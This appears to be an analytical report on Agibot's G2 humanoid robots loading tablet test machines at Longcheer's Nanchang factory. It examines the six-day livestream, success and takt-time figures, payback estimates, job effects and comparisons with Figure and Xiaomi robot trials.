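Unlike the robots in Nanchang, the Mianyang robots had to avoid forklifts and find a new route when a worker crossed their path. But their work required less precision, because a box on a shelf can be a few centimetres out of place, unlike a tablet in a fixture.

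| | Mianyang, July 2025 | Figure, May 2026 | Nanchang, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | customer's factory | Figure's headquarters | customer's factory |
| Work | carrying boxes | turning packages barcode down | loading test machines |
| Total running time | 3 hours | 200 hours | more than 64 hours |
| Longest possible stretch | 3 hours | 200 hours | 11 hours |
| Robots working at once | a team of unstated size | 1 | 8 |
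| Published count | over 800 boxes per shift | 249,560 packages | 64,828 tasks |

Agibot's broadcasts grew from three hours in Mianyang to one eight-hour shift in Nanchang in April and six eleven-hour shifts in June, all at customers' sites. Figure's run was longer than all of these broadcasts combined, but if all eight G2s worked throughout, Agibot's June test covered more than 500 robot-hours, compared with Figure's 200.

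### From a livestream to a reliable installation

Agibot told 证券时报 that the Nanchang broadcast had proved its robots stable enough for large-scale use in factories. That conclusion follows only if the video is an accurate record, the conditions resembled normal production, the robots did not depend on a lot of hidden help, and the six days were typical of the months after them.

The video is probably genuine. Agibot says it was neither edited nor rehearsed. The rehearsal claim is a little odd because the robots had been doing the same job for 100 days, but that practice counts in their favour. A live broadcast prevents a company from showing only its best attempts, as robot makers often do in short clips. It also makes faults hard to hide, and the problem with the stacked tablets became public.

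A success rate of 99.99% is hard to check by watching, though. At about 1,000 tasks an hour, one failure in 10,000 tasks means one every ten hours. Even if the robots had failed ten times as often, someone who watched the whole section for an hour would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures. Most viewers presumably stayed for minutes. Some faults are also hard to recognise by eye, such as a tablet that sits slightly crooked and fails a radio test. To check the rate, somebody would have to compare the recording with the logs of the robots and the test machines.

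The Nanchang test's greatest advantage over Figure's was its realistic conditions. 上观新闻 quotes the Turkish blogger Esen Karatekin, who argues that Figure's 200 hours took place in a controlled environment while Agibot chose a harder test on a real line. Karatekin is right about the setting, because Longcheer needed the tablets, dozens of people depended on the robots' work, and the conveyor kept bringing more. An error on Figure's loop had no effect on production. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, made a similar point when asked about Figure's stream. According to Humanoid.guide, he replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," referring to his company's robots at customers such as Amazon and GXO.

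Longcheer's robotics department, however, had worked on the project for half a year and wanted it to succeed. Longcheer could also have chosen a week with few changes of tablet model. The line's normal output during the six days makes it unlikely that Longcheer slowed the conveyor for the robots, but it doesn't show how varied the work was.

The evidence is weakest on human help, because cameras aimed at the robots don't show how many engineers were in the next room or how often somebody adjusted a setting from a laptop. Agibot lists "operational support" among the things that must mature before factories can use such robots widely, but its results don't give the number of support staff. Two engineers for eight robots would be normal for a new installation. If both were still needed a year later, the robots would have replaced some loading work with more expensive engineering work.

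Public attention may also have improved the support. With millions of people watching, both companies had a strong incentive to keep their best engineers close by, and similar faults might take longer to clear in ordinary production. A log of interventions would resolve much of this uncertainty if it listed when each one happened, how long it took, who stepped in and what the company excluded from the count. An outside observer could check a sample of the entries against the video.

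Jungco makes the same kind of demand of Figure, whose results come from its own livestream, not an independent audit. Buyers will want to see the performance repeated at real sites, with figures for safety, uptime and cost. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, was impressed by the length of Figure's run but thought the machines still looked like a "science project" because they did one small part of package sorting and made visible mistakes. The G2s made far fewer mistakes, but their job was just as narrow.

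Six days are also too short to show wear. Gripper pads lose grip, cables in a moving arm fatigue, and batteries hold less charge after hundreds of cycles. A G2 on batteries would go through only about 18 charges in six shifts, but more than 900 in a year of 300 working days. Yao said the robots that had been on the line since March had done the same work every day, but Agibot's published record for those months consists mainly of the 60 problems and an undated downtime figure.

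## How the robots compare with human workers in pace and cost

Eight people did the loading and unloading in this testing section before the robots came. Eight G2s can now replace them completely, and the workers have moved to other posts, according to Yang Shukai, who leads deployment projects in Agibot's Genie business unit (胡, 2026, *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？*, a report from the factory for Yicai).

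One robot per worker is a more modest result than Agibot suggested in April, when it announced that a single G2 could "replace multiple manual processes". Each robot may even be replacing less than one worker. 胡 reports that a worker used to run seven test machines, whereas a robot on the line now communicates with four. If all eight robots have four machines each, the section has 32, which four or five people could run at the old ratio. Perhaps the section had more machines then, or the eight workers covered two shifts between them.

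The section still needs workers to change the robots' batteries during the lunch break and to deal with faults. Neither company has published how many people this takes.

### The pace the line needs

Factories compare a line's hourly output with its takt time, the number of seconds per unit that the customer's order allows. Zhang Long of Longcheer puts this line's takt time at 11.25 seconds, or 320 tablets an hour. The table compares the other published figures with that target.

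| | Tablets per hour | Seconds per tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Pace the customer needs | 320 | 11.25 |
| Agibot's maximum from April | 310 | 11.6 |
| First day of the livestream | 302 | 11.9 |
| All six days, over 64 hours | 275 | 13.1 |
| All six days, over 60 hours | 294 | 12.2 |

The last row is included because the robots stopped for an hour at lunch each day. Six 11-hour days minus those breaks come to 60 hours, so the published total of 64 hours must include some of the break time, unless the breaks were shorter than an hour.

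Ten working hours at the takt pace would produce 3,200 tablets. The line averaged about 2,940 a day, or 92 percent of that. The robots may not have caused the shortfall, because they can only test tablets that people further up the line have assembled.

Factories also allow 4 to 5 percent of the day for equipment faults, according to Ai Wen of Agibot in 证券时报's *机器人“进厂”成本等于2年人工成本？*. Agibot's reported "downtime loss" of under 4 percent would be within that allowance. Ai adds that robot engineers, whose habits come from the car industry, think in terms of a month without a single fault, and that reconciling the two approaches was harder than some of the technical work.

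### One tablet or two per cycle

In April Agibot said the G2 takes 19 to 20 seconds to complete one cycle of picking, loading, unloading and returning. At that speed, a robot that finishes one tablet per cycle can handle 180 to 189 an hour, so a test that every tablet has to pass needs at least two robots to reach 310 an hour.

However, Zhang Long told 胡 that a cycle takes 18 to 22 seconds but covers two tablets, "one picked up and one put down", which makes 9 to 11 seconds per tablet. If he means that the robot finishes two tablets in each cycle, one robot could do 310 an hour alone. It could also have done the 2,283 tasks of the April broadcast in well under eight hours, so the reports that only one robot worked that day may be right.

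He could also mean a swap, in which the robot takes a tested tablet out of the machine and puts the next one in. The robot handles two tablets per cycle but finishes only one, because each tablet has to be both loaded and unloaded. Two robots sharing a test would together finish one tablet every 9 to 11 seconds, which is the same figure. If Agibot divided the eight robots evenly among the four kinds of test, each test would have two.

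The choice affects the robots' utilisation, the share of the available time they spent working. The 64,828 tasks come to about 127 an hour for each robot, or one every 28 seconds, if all eight worked throughout.

| | One tablet per cycle | Two tablets per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Most tablets per robot per hour, at 20 seconds a cycle | 180 | 360 |
| Robots needed for 310 an hour at one test | 2 | 1 |
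| Utilisation during the livestream | about 70% | about 35% |

At 35 percent, four robots could have done the work of eight, so it would be odd for Longcheer to pay for the other four. This favors the swap but isn't conclusive, since a factory might want spare capacity on a line where dozens of people wait when something breaks.

### What a robot waits for

When utilisation is 70 percent, the other 30 percent can include time a robot spends waiting for a tablet to arrive, a test to finish, a neighbouring robot to move its arm, or a machine to send a signal, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the robots were slow or broken. According to Ai, when communication drops out, the robot tries several times to reconnect or uses the last information it had. Some robots also stop for people. *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant* (Qiao, 2025) reports that one of Agibot's older A2-W robots at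 the Mianyang car-parts factory halted all activity when a Yicai reporter walked up to it.

The robot probably waits longest for the test to finish. Suppose a robot looks after four test machines, each swap takes 20 seconds and each test takes 94 seconds. The 94 seconds is a hypothetical figure, chosen to match the June average. The robot serves all four machines in 80 seconds and returns to the first, which won't be ready for another 34 seconds. Each round therefore takes 114 seconds and yields four tablets, an average of one every 28.5 seconds.

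If the robot worked twice as fast, a swap would take 10 seconds, but the test would still take 94. The round would shrink only from 114 seconds to 104, raising output by less than a tenth. Giving the robot a fifth machine at its original speed would raise output by a quarter, because it would spend the waiting time on another tablet.

Similarly, the whole line can go only as fast as its slowest step. If four tests in a row can handle 360, 340, 310 and 330 tablets an hour, the line produces 310, and a faster robot at any of the other three tests only builds up a queue or waits longer for its next tablet. The slowest step might be a test or a person fitting a screen in the manual part of the line.

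Figure's robot at BMW's factory in South Carolina, which loaded sheet-metal parts, also seems to have spent a lot of time waiting. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) reports that it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars, with a target cycle of 84 seconds. If each car took one cycle, the robot needed about 700 hours for this work, or 56 percent of its running time.

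### A robot against a person

A worker at the Nanchang test machines took 9 seconds per tablet. Zhang Long's figure for the robot is 9 to 11 seconds, or 82 to 100 percent of the worker's speed, which agrees well with Ai's estimate that a G2 works at 80 to 90 percent of a person's efficiency.

But this works only if a single robot finishes a tablet in 9 to 11 seconds. If it takes two robots, each is about half as fast as a person, and Ai's figure must describe the section as a whole. The comparison also leaves out the number of machines. In the example above, a worker with seven machines and a 9-second swap would finish a tablet about every 15 seconds, nearly twice the robot's rate. Most of that lead comes from the three extra machines rather than from faster swaps.

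Zhang Long compares the G2 to a child of seven or eight, who has their own idea of how to put a tablet down but can't anticipate and react as quickly as an adult. He thinks the robots make up for this by not getting tired or upset, and says effective output has risen as a result. That may be true, but checking it would mean comparing output with the same line's before the robots arrived, and the published output is about normal.

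His colleague Li Long sounds less satisfied. He told Zhang that robots have to keep up with human workers while staying highly reliable, and that "That's the key problem we still need to solve." The two men don't really contradict each other, because Zhang Long is comparing the robots with the takt time, while Li is comparing them with people, who have more spare capacity. The robots meet the takt time only narrowly. A robot at the slow end of Zhang Long's range takes 11 seconds per tablet, but once the line has lost 4 percent of its time to faults, the line needs a tablet every 10.8 seconds to catch up.

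Running the robots faster may also make them less reliable. A faster robot has less time to sense whether a tablet has gone into its fixture properly, and may need more retries. 胡 says consumer electronics requires an overall success rate above 99.5 percent. The Nanchang robots were far above that in June, so Longcheer could in principle accept a somewhat lower success rate in exchange for speed. At 99.5 percent, though, the line would have about 15 failed tablets a day.

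Results from other sites suggest that robots can match human pace, given enough engineering. Huxiu reports that parcel-sorting robots from the Chinese company Robotera handled about 600 items an hour in the company's own building but only about 100 at a China Post centre in Shenzhen, where the light was poor and reflective and the parcels came in many shapes. Engineers trained models during the day and watched the robots at night. The rate reached about 900 in March 2026 and 1,200 at the end of May, as fast as the centre's best human sorters, who average somewhat over 1,000.

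### How long a G2 takes to pay for itself

The usual calculation is simple:

payback in months = (robot price + integration) / (monthly wages saved − monthly upkeep)

Integration covers fitting the robot into the line. Upkeep covers repairs, software and the people who look after the machine.

Ordinary workers at Longcheer's factory earn 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, plus social insurance and allowances. The full cost might be about 8,000 yuan a month, though that is an assumption. 胡 puts the robot's price at several hundred thousand yuan, which fits Longcheer's framework order of several hundred million yuan for nearly 1,000 G2s. Ai told 证券时报 that a G2 costs about as much as two years of labour, which would be 192,000 yuan at the assumed 8,000 a month. It isn't entirely clear whether Ai meant the customer's price or Agibot's own cost, because Ai then spoke of profit margins growing as the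 hardware gets cheaper.

So 200,000 yuan is a reasonable low estimate of the price. The high estimate comes from an industry insider, who told Qiao in July 2025 that robots similar to the A2-W cost 400,000 to 800,000 yuan. The bottom of that range would still count as "several hundred thousand".

Integration and upkeep costs are harder to find for the G2. Agility Robotics has published both for its humanoid, Digit, in documents for its stock-market listing. Huxiu gives the figures as $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. At the same proportions, a G2 priced at 200,000 yuan would cost 20,000 yuan to integrate and 3,000 yuan a month for upkeep.

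| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot price (yuan) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Integration | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Workers replaced | 2, one per shift | 1 | 1 |
| Wages saved per month | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Upkeep per month | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Payback | 17 months | 44 months | 88 months |

In the unfavourable case, payback would take longer than the five years of use that Agility assumes for Digit, so the robot would probably wear out before its buyer recovered the cost. If upkeep rose with the price, to 6,000 yuan a month, payback would take more than 18 years.

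The second shift makes the biggest difference. Yang says the G2s can work days and nights, but in the livestream they worked only days. By the same calculation, a robot could cost up to about 284,000 yuan and break even in two years if it replaced a worker on each of two shifts, but only about 109,000 if it worked one shift. At Ai's price, a G2 that stops work at seven is too expensive by nearly half.

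These estimates are still better than those for the A2-W a year earlier. Xiang Minglang, chief engineer at the Mianyang factory, told Qiao that one A2-W did the work of 0.7 workers in normal operation and could do the work of 1.4 to 2 if it ran around the clock. At a labour cost of 80,000 yuan per worker a year, even the cheapest robot in the insider's range would have taken about seven years to pay for itself if it did the work of 0.7 workers, and two and a half years if it did the work of two, excluding upkeep.

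### What payback claims leave out

Ai's "two years of labour" means a payback time of two years only if the robot costs nothing to install or maintain.

Agility's own claim that a customer recovers the initial investment in about 1.1 years has the same weakness. According to Huxiu, this is the $200,000 price divided by the wages saved in a year, at $30.50 an hour for 120 hours a week. Including deployment and maintenance costs raises it to about 1.4 years, which is still good, but the 120 hours are a plan and no customer has reported them. A Digit would need about five years to pay for itself at today's wages if it worked the schedule that Figure's robot had at BMW, ten hours a day, five days a week.

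Agility's claim also assumes that every running hour is an hour of useful work. A robot that waits 30 percent of the time can still replace a whole worker if the worker would have waited too, but not if the robot is idle because it is stuck. Huxiu's article says no company has published the price, working hours, interventions and savings for the same project. The Nanchang test comes closer than most, with known hours and output and a rough price, but the interventions and savings are missing.

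The engineers' time is missing as well. According to 胡, the two teams spent nearly ten months getting to the June result, including the work before the first robot reached the factory. That time could easily cost more than the table's 20,000 yuan per robot if it is spread over eight robots, but it would matter much less over 1,000. Yao Maoqing of Agibot told China Daily that copying the first workstation takes only one to two weeks. Maintenance costs are also uncertain. One industry source told 胡 that a robot has to run for more than 10,000 hours before a factory can judge them, and the G2s at Longcheer had run for about 3,000 at the time of the livestream.

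Product cycles make a long payback risky. New models used to come every two or three years, but now they come about every six months, and the first order is often the largest. Even a payback of 17 months, the favourable case, spans about three generations of tablet. A robot therefore has to switch to the next product, or to other work, before it has earned back its price. Since November some G2s at Longcheer have also been fitting speakers, and Agibot says the same robot can do both jobs without custom modifications, according to IT之家. Each change would still add some retraining costs.

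Longcheer's order for 1,000 robots is some evidence that they save money, since a company with gross margins of perhaps 6 to 10 percent, the usual range in its business, would be unlikely to buy them at a loss. But *借壳传闻终结！智元从30万到10亿营收仅用三年，转身冲刺港股* (胡, 2026) points out that Longcheer has also invested in Agibot. The order is weaker evidence as a result, because Longcheer also gains if Agibot's sales grow. Such arrangements are common in the industry and break no rules. Ai says Agibot currently cares more about collecting data from real workplaces, which gives it a reason to accept a thin profit for now.

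Eight workers at 8,000 yuan a month cost only about 0.84 yuan per tablet on a line that makes 2,940 tablets a day, 26 days a month. The robots would save about 0.52 yuan per tablet after upkeep, not counting the cost of the robots themselves. Fixed arms are cheaper and faster, and could save more as long as the work stays the same.

### Labour shortage and lost jobs

Agibot presents the robots as a solution to a worker shortage. Yao told China Daily that they help with difficult recruitment and high turnover, cut training costs, and reduce the quality problems that come with turnover. The robots also don't have moods or miss work without notice.

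The factory's experience supports much of this. Zhang Long told 胡 that young workers stay about three months, or six at most, because the work is repetitive and intense, and that most of the workforce is replaced within a year. At that rate, Longcheer has to fill each post two to four times a year, so the eight posts in the testing section need 16 to 32 new people annually, each of whom has to learn the job.

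Recruitment and training costs belong in the payback calculation. If recruiting and training one person costs 4,000 yuan, again an assumption, and a post has to be filled three times a year, a robot saves another 1,000 yuan a month. In the middle case, the payback period falls from 44 months to 37.

People apply for these jobs but then leave, so the shortage is of workers willing to stay under the present conditions and pay. Higher wages or less monotonous work might keep some of them. A 20 percent raise for the eight testers would add only about 0.17 yuan to the cost of a tablet. But Longcheer could hardly raise only their pay, and a raise for the whole factory would be a serious expense given its profit margins.

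High turnover also makes job losses hard to see. The eight testers kept their employment, but eight posts disappeared. When most workers leave within six months, a factory can eliminate hundreds of posts by not replacing workers who leave, without dismissing anybody. This affects the people it would have hired next, and no account of the livestream mentions them. If Longcheer's nearly 1,000 robots each replaced one worker, nearly 1,000 posts would disappear, or twice that if the robots worked two shifts, as the favourable payback case requires. Ai expects Agibot's industrial deployments to reach on the order of 10,000 robots in 2027.

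Robots also create some work. Xiang told Qiao that operating and maintaining them takes more technical skill than the jobs they replace, which adds to the expense. For a worker who can get the training, this might be a better job than loading test machines. There will be far fewer of these jobs, though, because Xiang's ideal is one person managing several robots remotely, and a factory would have little reason to buy robots if each one needed its own technician.

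## Whether the result carries over to other work

New tablet models arrive about every six months, so a G2 robot will need other work long before it has paid for itself. The Nanchang result is worth much more if the robots can repeat it on other production lines and in other jobs.

### What "deployed" can mean

The strictest standard is Yao Maoqing's goal of a robot that works right away, like a new car. Zhang reports that Agibot calls such a robot "deployment-ready", to distinguish it from a development platform, which engineers first have to program for its job. The G2s in Nanchang did not meet that standard in June.

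In a more ordinary sense, a robot is deployed when it does normal production work and the factory would lose output without it. The G2s have met that standard since they moved to the main line in March. Their months on the side line were a pilot, in which the customer tries a machine and can switch it off without much harm. A formal acceptance test separates a pilot from deployment more clearly. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that robots from the Chinese company Galaxy General passed one in March at a plant owned by the battery maker CATL, and have since replaced workers in carrying and picking there.

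Agibot has announced the step from pilot to deployment several times. In August 2025 Fulin P.M. ordered nearly 100 A2-W robots for its Mianyang factory, and Agibot called this the shift from verifying the technology to large-scale commercial deployment, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Agibot described the Nanchang installation in similar terms in April 2026. In July Yao told China Daily that the industry would make this transition that year.

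Doing a job at one station, repeating it at another, and learning a new job are separate achievements. A planning form on the Beijing city government's website, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）* (2026), has separate boxes for copying a job within one organisation, copying it within an industry, and taking robots into other industries.

It can be hard to tell a copy of an existing job from a new one. Cang Yu, a vice-president at Galaxy General, gives the example of battery packs that have the same specification but need labels in different places for different carmakers. A conventional machine might need a refit to handle the change, while a trained robot might need only a few hours of retraining.

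### Six set-up times

Agibot's published set-up times range from 15 minutes to four months, but they measure different pieces of work.

| Time | Work it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at best | calibrating a robot to its surroundings | Leitech |
| tens of minutes | learning one skill on the pilot line | Agibot, November 2025 |
| up to 4 hours | retraining for another product | CnTechPost |
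| 36 hours | getting the robots working on the production line | AGIBOT |
| 1 to 2 weeks | repeating the job at another station | China Daily |
| about 4 months | the first station | China Daily |

The 36 hours do not include the preparation in simulation, which replaced months of debugging in the factory, according to CnTechPost. If they are working hours, they equal more than three of the factory's eleven-hour days. Setting up a copy presumably takes longer than 36 hours because someone also has to deliver the robot, connect it to its test machines and watch it run for a while.

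CnTechPost counts the four months from the start of the project, while Leitech counts them from the first robot's arrival at the factory. The robot arrived in December and moved to the main line in mid-March, at most three and a half months later, so Leitech's count probably ends at the April announcement. The "nearly ten months" in 胡's account start earlier and end with the June livestream.

None of these times covers a new job from beginning to end. Li Long of Longcheer told Zhang that every new application still needs general pre-training and job-specific post-training by engineers. The "tens of minutes" could cover only the last part of this. Engineers have to decide what counts as success before the robot can practise, and connect the skill to the rest of the line afterwards.

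If one crew needs four months to set up the first station and two weeks for each copy, it would finish twelve stations that do the same job in about nine months. Twelve stations with different jobs, at four months each, would take the same crew four years. The real figure for different jobs should be lower, since later ones can reuse software and connections to the factory's systems, but setting up a new job will still take much longer than copying an existing one.

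Agibot is trying to rely less on its own engineers. It trains outside developers to maintain and debug its robots, and it has released Genie Studio Agent, a platform partners can use to build their own applications.

### From eight robots to a hundred

In April Agibot planned to have 100 robots deployed by the third quarter of 2026. Leitech reported in July that all 100 would be at Longcheer's factory, as a step towards Li Long's plan for nearly 1,000. CnTechPost mentions the 100 together with an expansion into car and semiconductor factories, so some may have been for other customers.

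It is unclear whether Longcheer reached 100. IT之家 gives no robot count in its November report on the factory.

The plan to go from eight robots to 100 within the quarter's 13 weeks was ambitious, since it meant adding about seven a week. If each robot takes one to two weeks to install and a crew installs one at a time, Longcheer would need 7 to 14 crews working in parallel, though a crew could probably handle several similar robots together.

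Longcheer would also need enough work for 100 robots. At eight robots per testing section, that would take 12 or 13 lines like the one in the livestream, unless the robots were given other jobs.

### Fitting speakers

On 27 November Agibot announced that G2s at Longcheer had begun installing speaker boxes, which are small enclosed speaker modules, as part of regular production.

This should be harder than loading a test machine, mainly because the parts are smaller and fit more tightly. The G2's arm returns to a position within 0.1 mm. If a fixture leaves 1 mm of room on each side of a tablet, that error uses up a tenth of the room. If the pocket for a speaker leaves 0.2 mm, it uses up half, before any error from the camera or the grip. (Both gaps are invented, but the second is plausible for a part inside a tablet.)

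Mistakes in fitting a speaker are also harder to undo. A robot can lift a crooked tablet and lower it again without harm, but a speaker may have adhesive on its back or contacts that bend. A test machine checks a tablet within seconds of loading, but a badly seated speaker might go unnoticed until the audio test near the end of the line. To count successes properly, Longcheer would have to trace failures in that test back to the robot that fitted the speaker.

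IT之家 doesn't report a success rate or cycle time for the speaker work, or how long the preparation took, which would be the first real set-up time for a second job. The announcement came five months after the livestream. If engineers started right after the livestream, the second job took about as long to set up as the first, but they may have started much later.

The Beijing planning form suggests what a customer might require. Its sample job is plugging test connectors into battery packs, with at least 99 percent success, at most 15 seconds per operation, and errors of no more than 0.5 mm and 0.5 degrees. A robot that only just met those limits would fail about once every 25 minutes. Its 1 percent failure rate would be a hundred times the rate Agibot reported for the tablets, so a speaker-fitting robot could have a success rate well below 99.99 percent and still be acceptable.

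Agibot says the speaker job confirms again that its system can be copied from one process to another. The job does show that a G2 can do more than load test machines. But it is one additional job, in a factory where the engineers already knew the robots and the software, and the claim is about how easily the robots can be set up for the next job.

### Xiaomi's car factory

Xiaomi has published more figures for a comparable job, in which its humanoids load self-tapping nuts at a station in its own car factory. In the first test, in March 2026, a robot worked for three hours with a 76-second cycle and succeeded on both sides at once in 90.2 percent of attempts, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026).

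The difficulties in Xiaomi's trial were typical of assembly. Particle News' *Xiaomi's humanoid robot completes 3-hour autonomous trial on auto line* lists the ones Xiaomi named: the nut has to line up with locating pins, the grooves inside the nuts vary, the robot doesn't hold every nut at the same angle, and magnetic force pulls on the parts.

Xiaomi reported in its *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that the success rate at this station had risen to 98 percent by July. Three hours of 76-second cycles is about 142 attempts, so the robot failed about 14 times in March, which gives a 95% interval of 84 to 94 percent for its success rate. If the July test was equally long, the robot failed about three times, with an interval of 94 to 99 percent. The intervals barely overlap, so the improvement is probably real.

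A cycle counts as a success only if both sides succeed. If the sides fail independently, the robot's 98 percent success rate for the pair means about 99 percent for each side. TechNode reports a success rate one percentage point higher for human workers, but if Xiaomi counted the workers' results per side, the gap would disappear.

The slow cycle makes these rates easier to tolerate than they would be in Nanchang. With a 98 percent success rate, the nut robot fails about once an hour. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, called keeping pace with production the "huge, hard-to-cross chasm" between laboratory and factory, according to EqualOcean.

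On 3 November Xiaomi announced its robots' first full eight-hour shift. They spent it sorting side covers for the centre console, not loading nuts, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

| | March | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | loading nuts | loading nuts | sorting side covers |
| Duration | 3 hours | not given | 8 hours |
| Success rate | 90.2% | 98% | not given |

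The 98 percent success rate doesn't apply to the eight-hour shift. The latest published rate for the side covers is 90 percent, from July. Xiaomi says the robots met the day's production needs and corrected their own errors, which is possible even at 90 percent. If a robot notices every failure and retries once with the same odds, it places 99 percent of the covers correctly.

*Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) relays the news site Electrek's observation that Xiaomi did not give the number of parts either. Two humanoids did the sorting, helped by a third robot with a human-like upper body on wheels. According to a blog that Maxam cites, they recharged after about three hours and again after six. In July, Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* had already noted that Xiaomi had not given the cycle time,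 uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts.

Agibot's June figures are more complete than Xiaomi's, and its robots worked for an outside customer. But Xiaomi described its work more modestly. Xiaomi's Lei Jun called the March work a trial and expects large numbers of robots in the company's factories within five years, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026).

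### A model with 100,000 hours of training data

Reports on the eight-hour shift often mention a model that Xiaomi trained on 100,000 hours of data. That model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, came out in July. The factory robots used an older model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, in March. Gasgoo links Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to a trial in Xiaomi's staff apartments, where it handled more than 50 tasks across three rooms in runs of over 30 minutes. Xiaomi may also have used it for the November shift, but Gasgoo doesn't report that.

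People recorded the 100,000 hours of data with handheld grippers and cameras in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026)*, the paper by Xiaomi's robotics team. Maxam wrongly describes it as robot data. A separate AI model labelled the recordings in about two weeks. The team then post-trained its own model on about 10,000 hours of further data, mostly from real robots, so that it could control a robot's body and follow ordinary instructions.

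The team pre-trained versions of the model on different amounts of data, up to 20,000 hours, to see how much the recordings help. It then tested these versions on household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms the robots had never seen.

| Hours of pre-training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The last doubling added six percentage points to the success rate. Even if every further doubling added as much, 100,000 hours would raise it to only about 89 percent.

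The team also taught the full model four jobs that were missing from its own robot data, including packing a phone and refilling a printer. With an average of nine hours of examples per job, it succeeded in 75 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent for π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that Agibot's researchers had also used. The 75 percent figure is based on only 40 attempts, ten per job, so the true rate could be from about 60 to 86 percent.

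This fits Li Long's description of the work. Good pre-training makes a new job easier to learn, but a factory can't use a robot that fails one time in four. The rest of the improvement has to come from engineers working on that job. At the nut station, that work took Xiaomi four months.

### Battery cells at SAIC-GM

In Agibot's other example of factory work, also from March 2026, a robot works on the battery line for the Buick Electra E7 at a plant of SAIC-GM, a joint venture between the Chinese carmaker SAIC and General Motors. Gasgoo reports that the robot positions things to within 0.1 mm, processes 2D and depth images of several battery cells in one second, and takes about two seconds per unit.

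The two-second figure can't be for a full loading cycle like the one in Nanchang, which takes about ten times as long. The "unit" is probably a single cell and the action a short one. The robot may photograph several cells at once and then deal with them one after another. Gasgoo doesn't name the action or give a success rate, running time or number of robots. The 0.1 mm precision is tighter than the 1 mm that China Daily gave for the tablets, but without a success rate it is little evidence of reliability.

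The robot also has its own name, Nengzai No. 1, and Agibot developed it jointly with SAIC-GM. Joint development is a reasonable way to get a robot onto a demanding line, but it is quite different from buying a finished product. The SAIC-GM project is therefore good evidence that Agibot can adapt its technology to another industry, but weaker evidence that the Nanchang installation will carry over to other work.

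Xinhua describes another job in the car industry, where a G2 taps screw holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part, and the robot takes as little as 12.9. (Xinhua names the maker as PIABOT Robotics, but also credits the robot with 2,283 tasks in eight hours, which is Agibot's April result.) In Nanchang, the robots are at best as fast as people, so their pace in one job is a poor guide to their pace in another.

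### Where the 15,000 robots go

Agibot had built 15,000 robots by the end of June. In the same week it told Zhang that it expected to deliver more than 1,000 by the end of 2026 to semiconductor plants, car-parts makers, warehouses and commercial services. That is about 7 percent of the number it had already built. The list doesn't mention consumer electronics, so the figure may not include Longcheer's robots, but even if Longcheer took another 1,000, most of the 15,000 would be outside these industries.

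Agibot's accounts of the milestone don't break the total down by customer, but its products give some indication. Leitech describes the full-size A3 Ultra as a robot for public services and reception, and a version of the smaller X2 as a teaching robot. Sixty Agibot robots guided visitors and carried items at a Shanghai AI conference in July. The company also sells ready-made packages for shop assistance, security patrols and cleaning, according to Gasgoo, and it supplies researchers. Its range includes four-legged robots, and Gasgoo calls the 15,000 "embodied AI robots" where Zhang calls them humanoids, so some may not be humanoids even in the loose sense.

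Other robots work only to produce training data. Xinhua reports that a centre in Cixi, near Ningbo, has 40 robots from unnamed makers and expects more than 90 hours of effective training a day from them, or a little over two hours per robot.

So the production total is a measure of Agibot's manufacturing, and says very little about how many factories rely on its robots.

### Forecasts

Yao expects Agibot to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. It built about 10,000 in the first half of the year, so it would need to build 30,000 to 40,000 in the second half, three to four times as many. Gasgoo puts Agibot's capacity at more than 100,000 a year, which would be enough. According to a Yicai headline from 12 November, China's total humanoid output may pass 100,000 this year.

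Demand is less certain. Zhan Kun, who runs Agibot's supply chain, told China Daily that the main bottleneck is finding more uses that make commercial sense. Leitech estimates that a humanoid replacing two workers in an electronics factory saves about 140,000 yuan a year in wages but costs 180,000 in depreciation and maintenance, so each robot would lose about 40,000 yuan a year.

The Swiss bank UBS forecasts demand of about 86 million humanoids by 2050, in a market worth $1.4 to $1.7 trillion. That works out at $16,000 to $20,000 per robot, well below the 200,000 yuan or so that a G2 seems to cost. But UBS analyst Phyllis Wang told Zhang that an "electric vehicle moment", with annual sales jumping from millions to tens of millions, is unlikely before 2030. She cited immature AI, too little training data and a lack of regulation. Agibot could meet its 2026 target of 50,000 robots without contradicting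 her forecast, which concerns annual sales in the millions.

Wan Xin of UQI, a logistics subsidiary of the robot maker UBTECH, is more optimistic. Wan told a Gasgoo conference that Chinese car factories will need at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years. That figure equals 15 percent of the factories' 5 million workers, at one robot per worker, and the 15 percent is an assumption by a company that sells robots.

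Lou Lingtong, whose company Aitu also sells robots, is more cautious and expects factories to spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots in individual processes, then start combining several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. Agibot hopes for roughly 10,000 industrial robots in 2027, in the middle of that testing period. To reach that number, it would probably have to install most of them in jobs that its robots already do.
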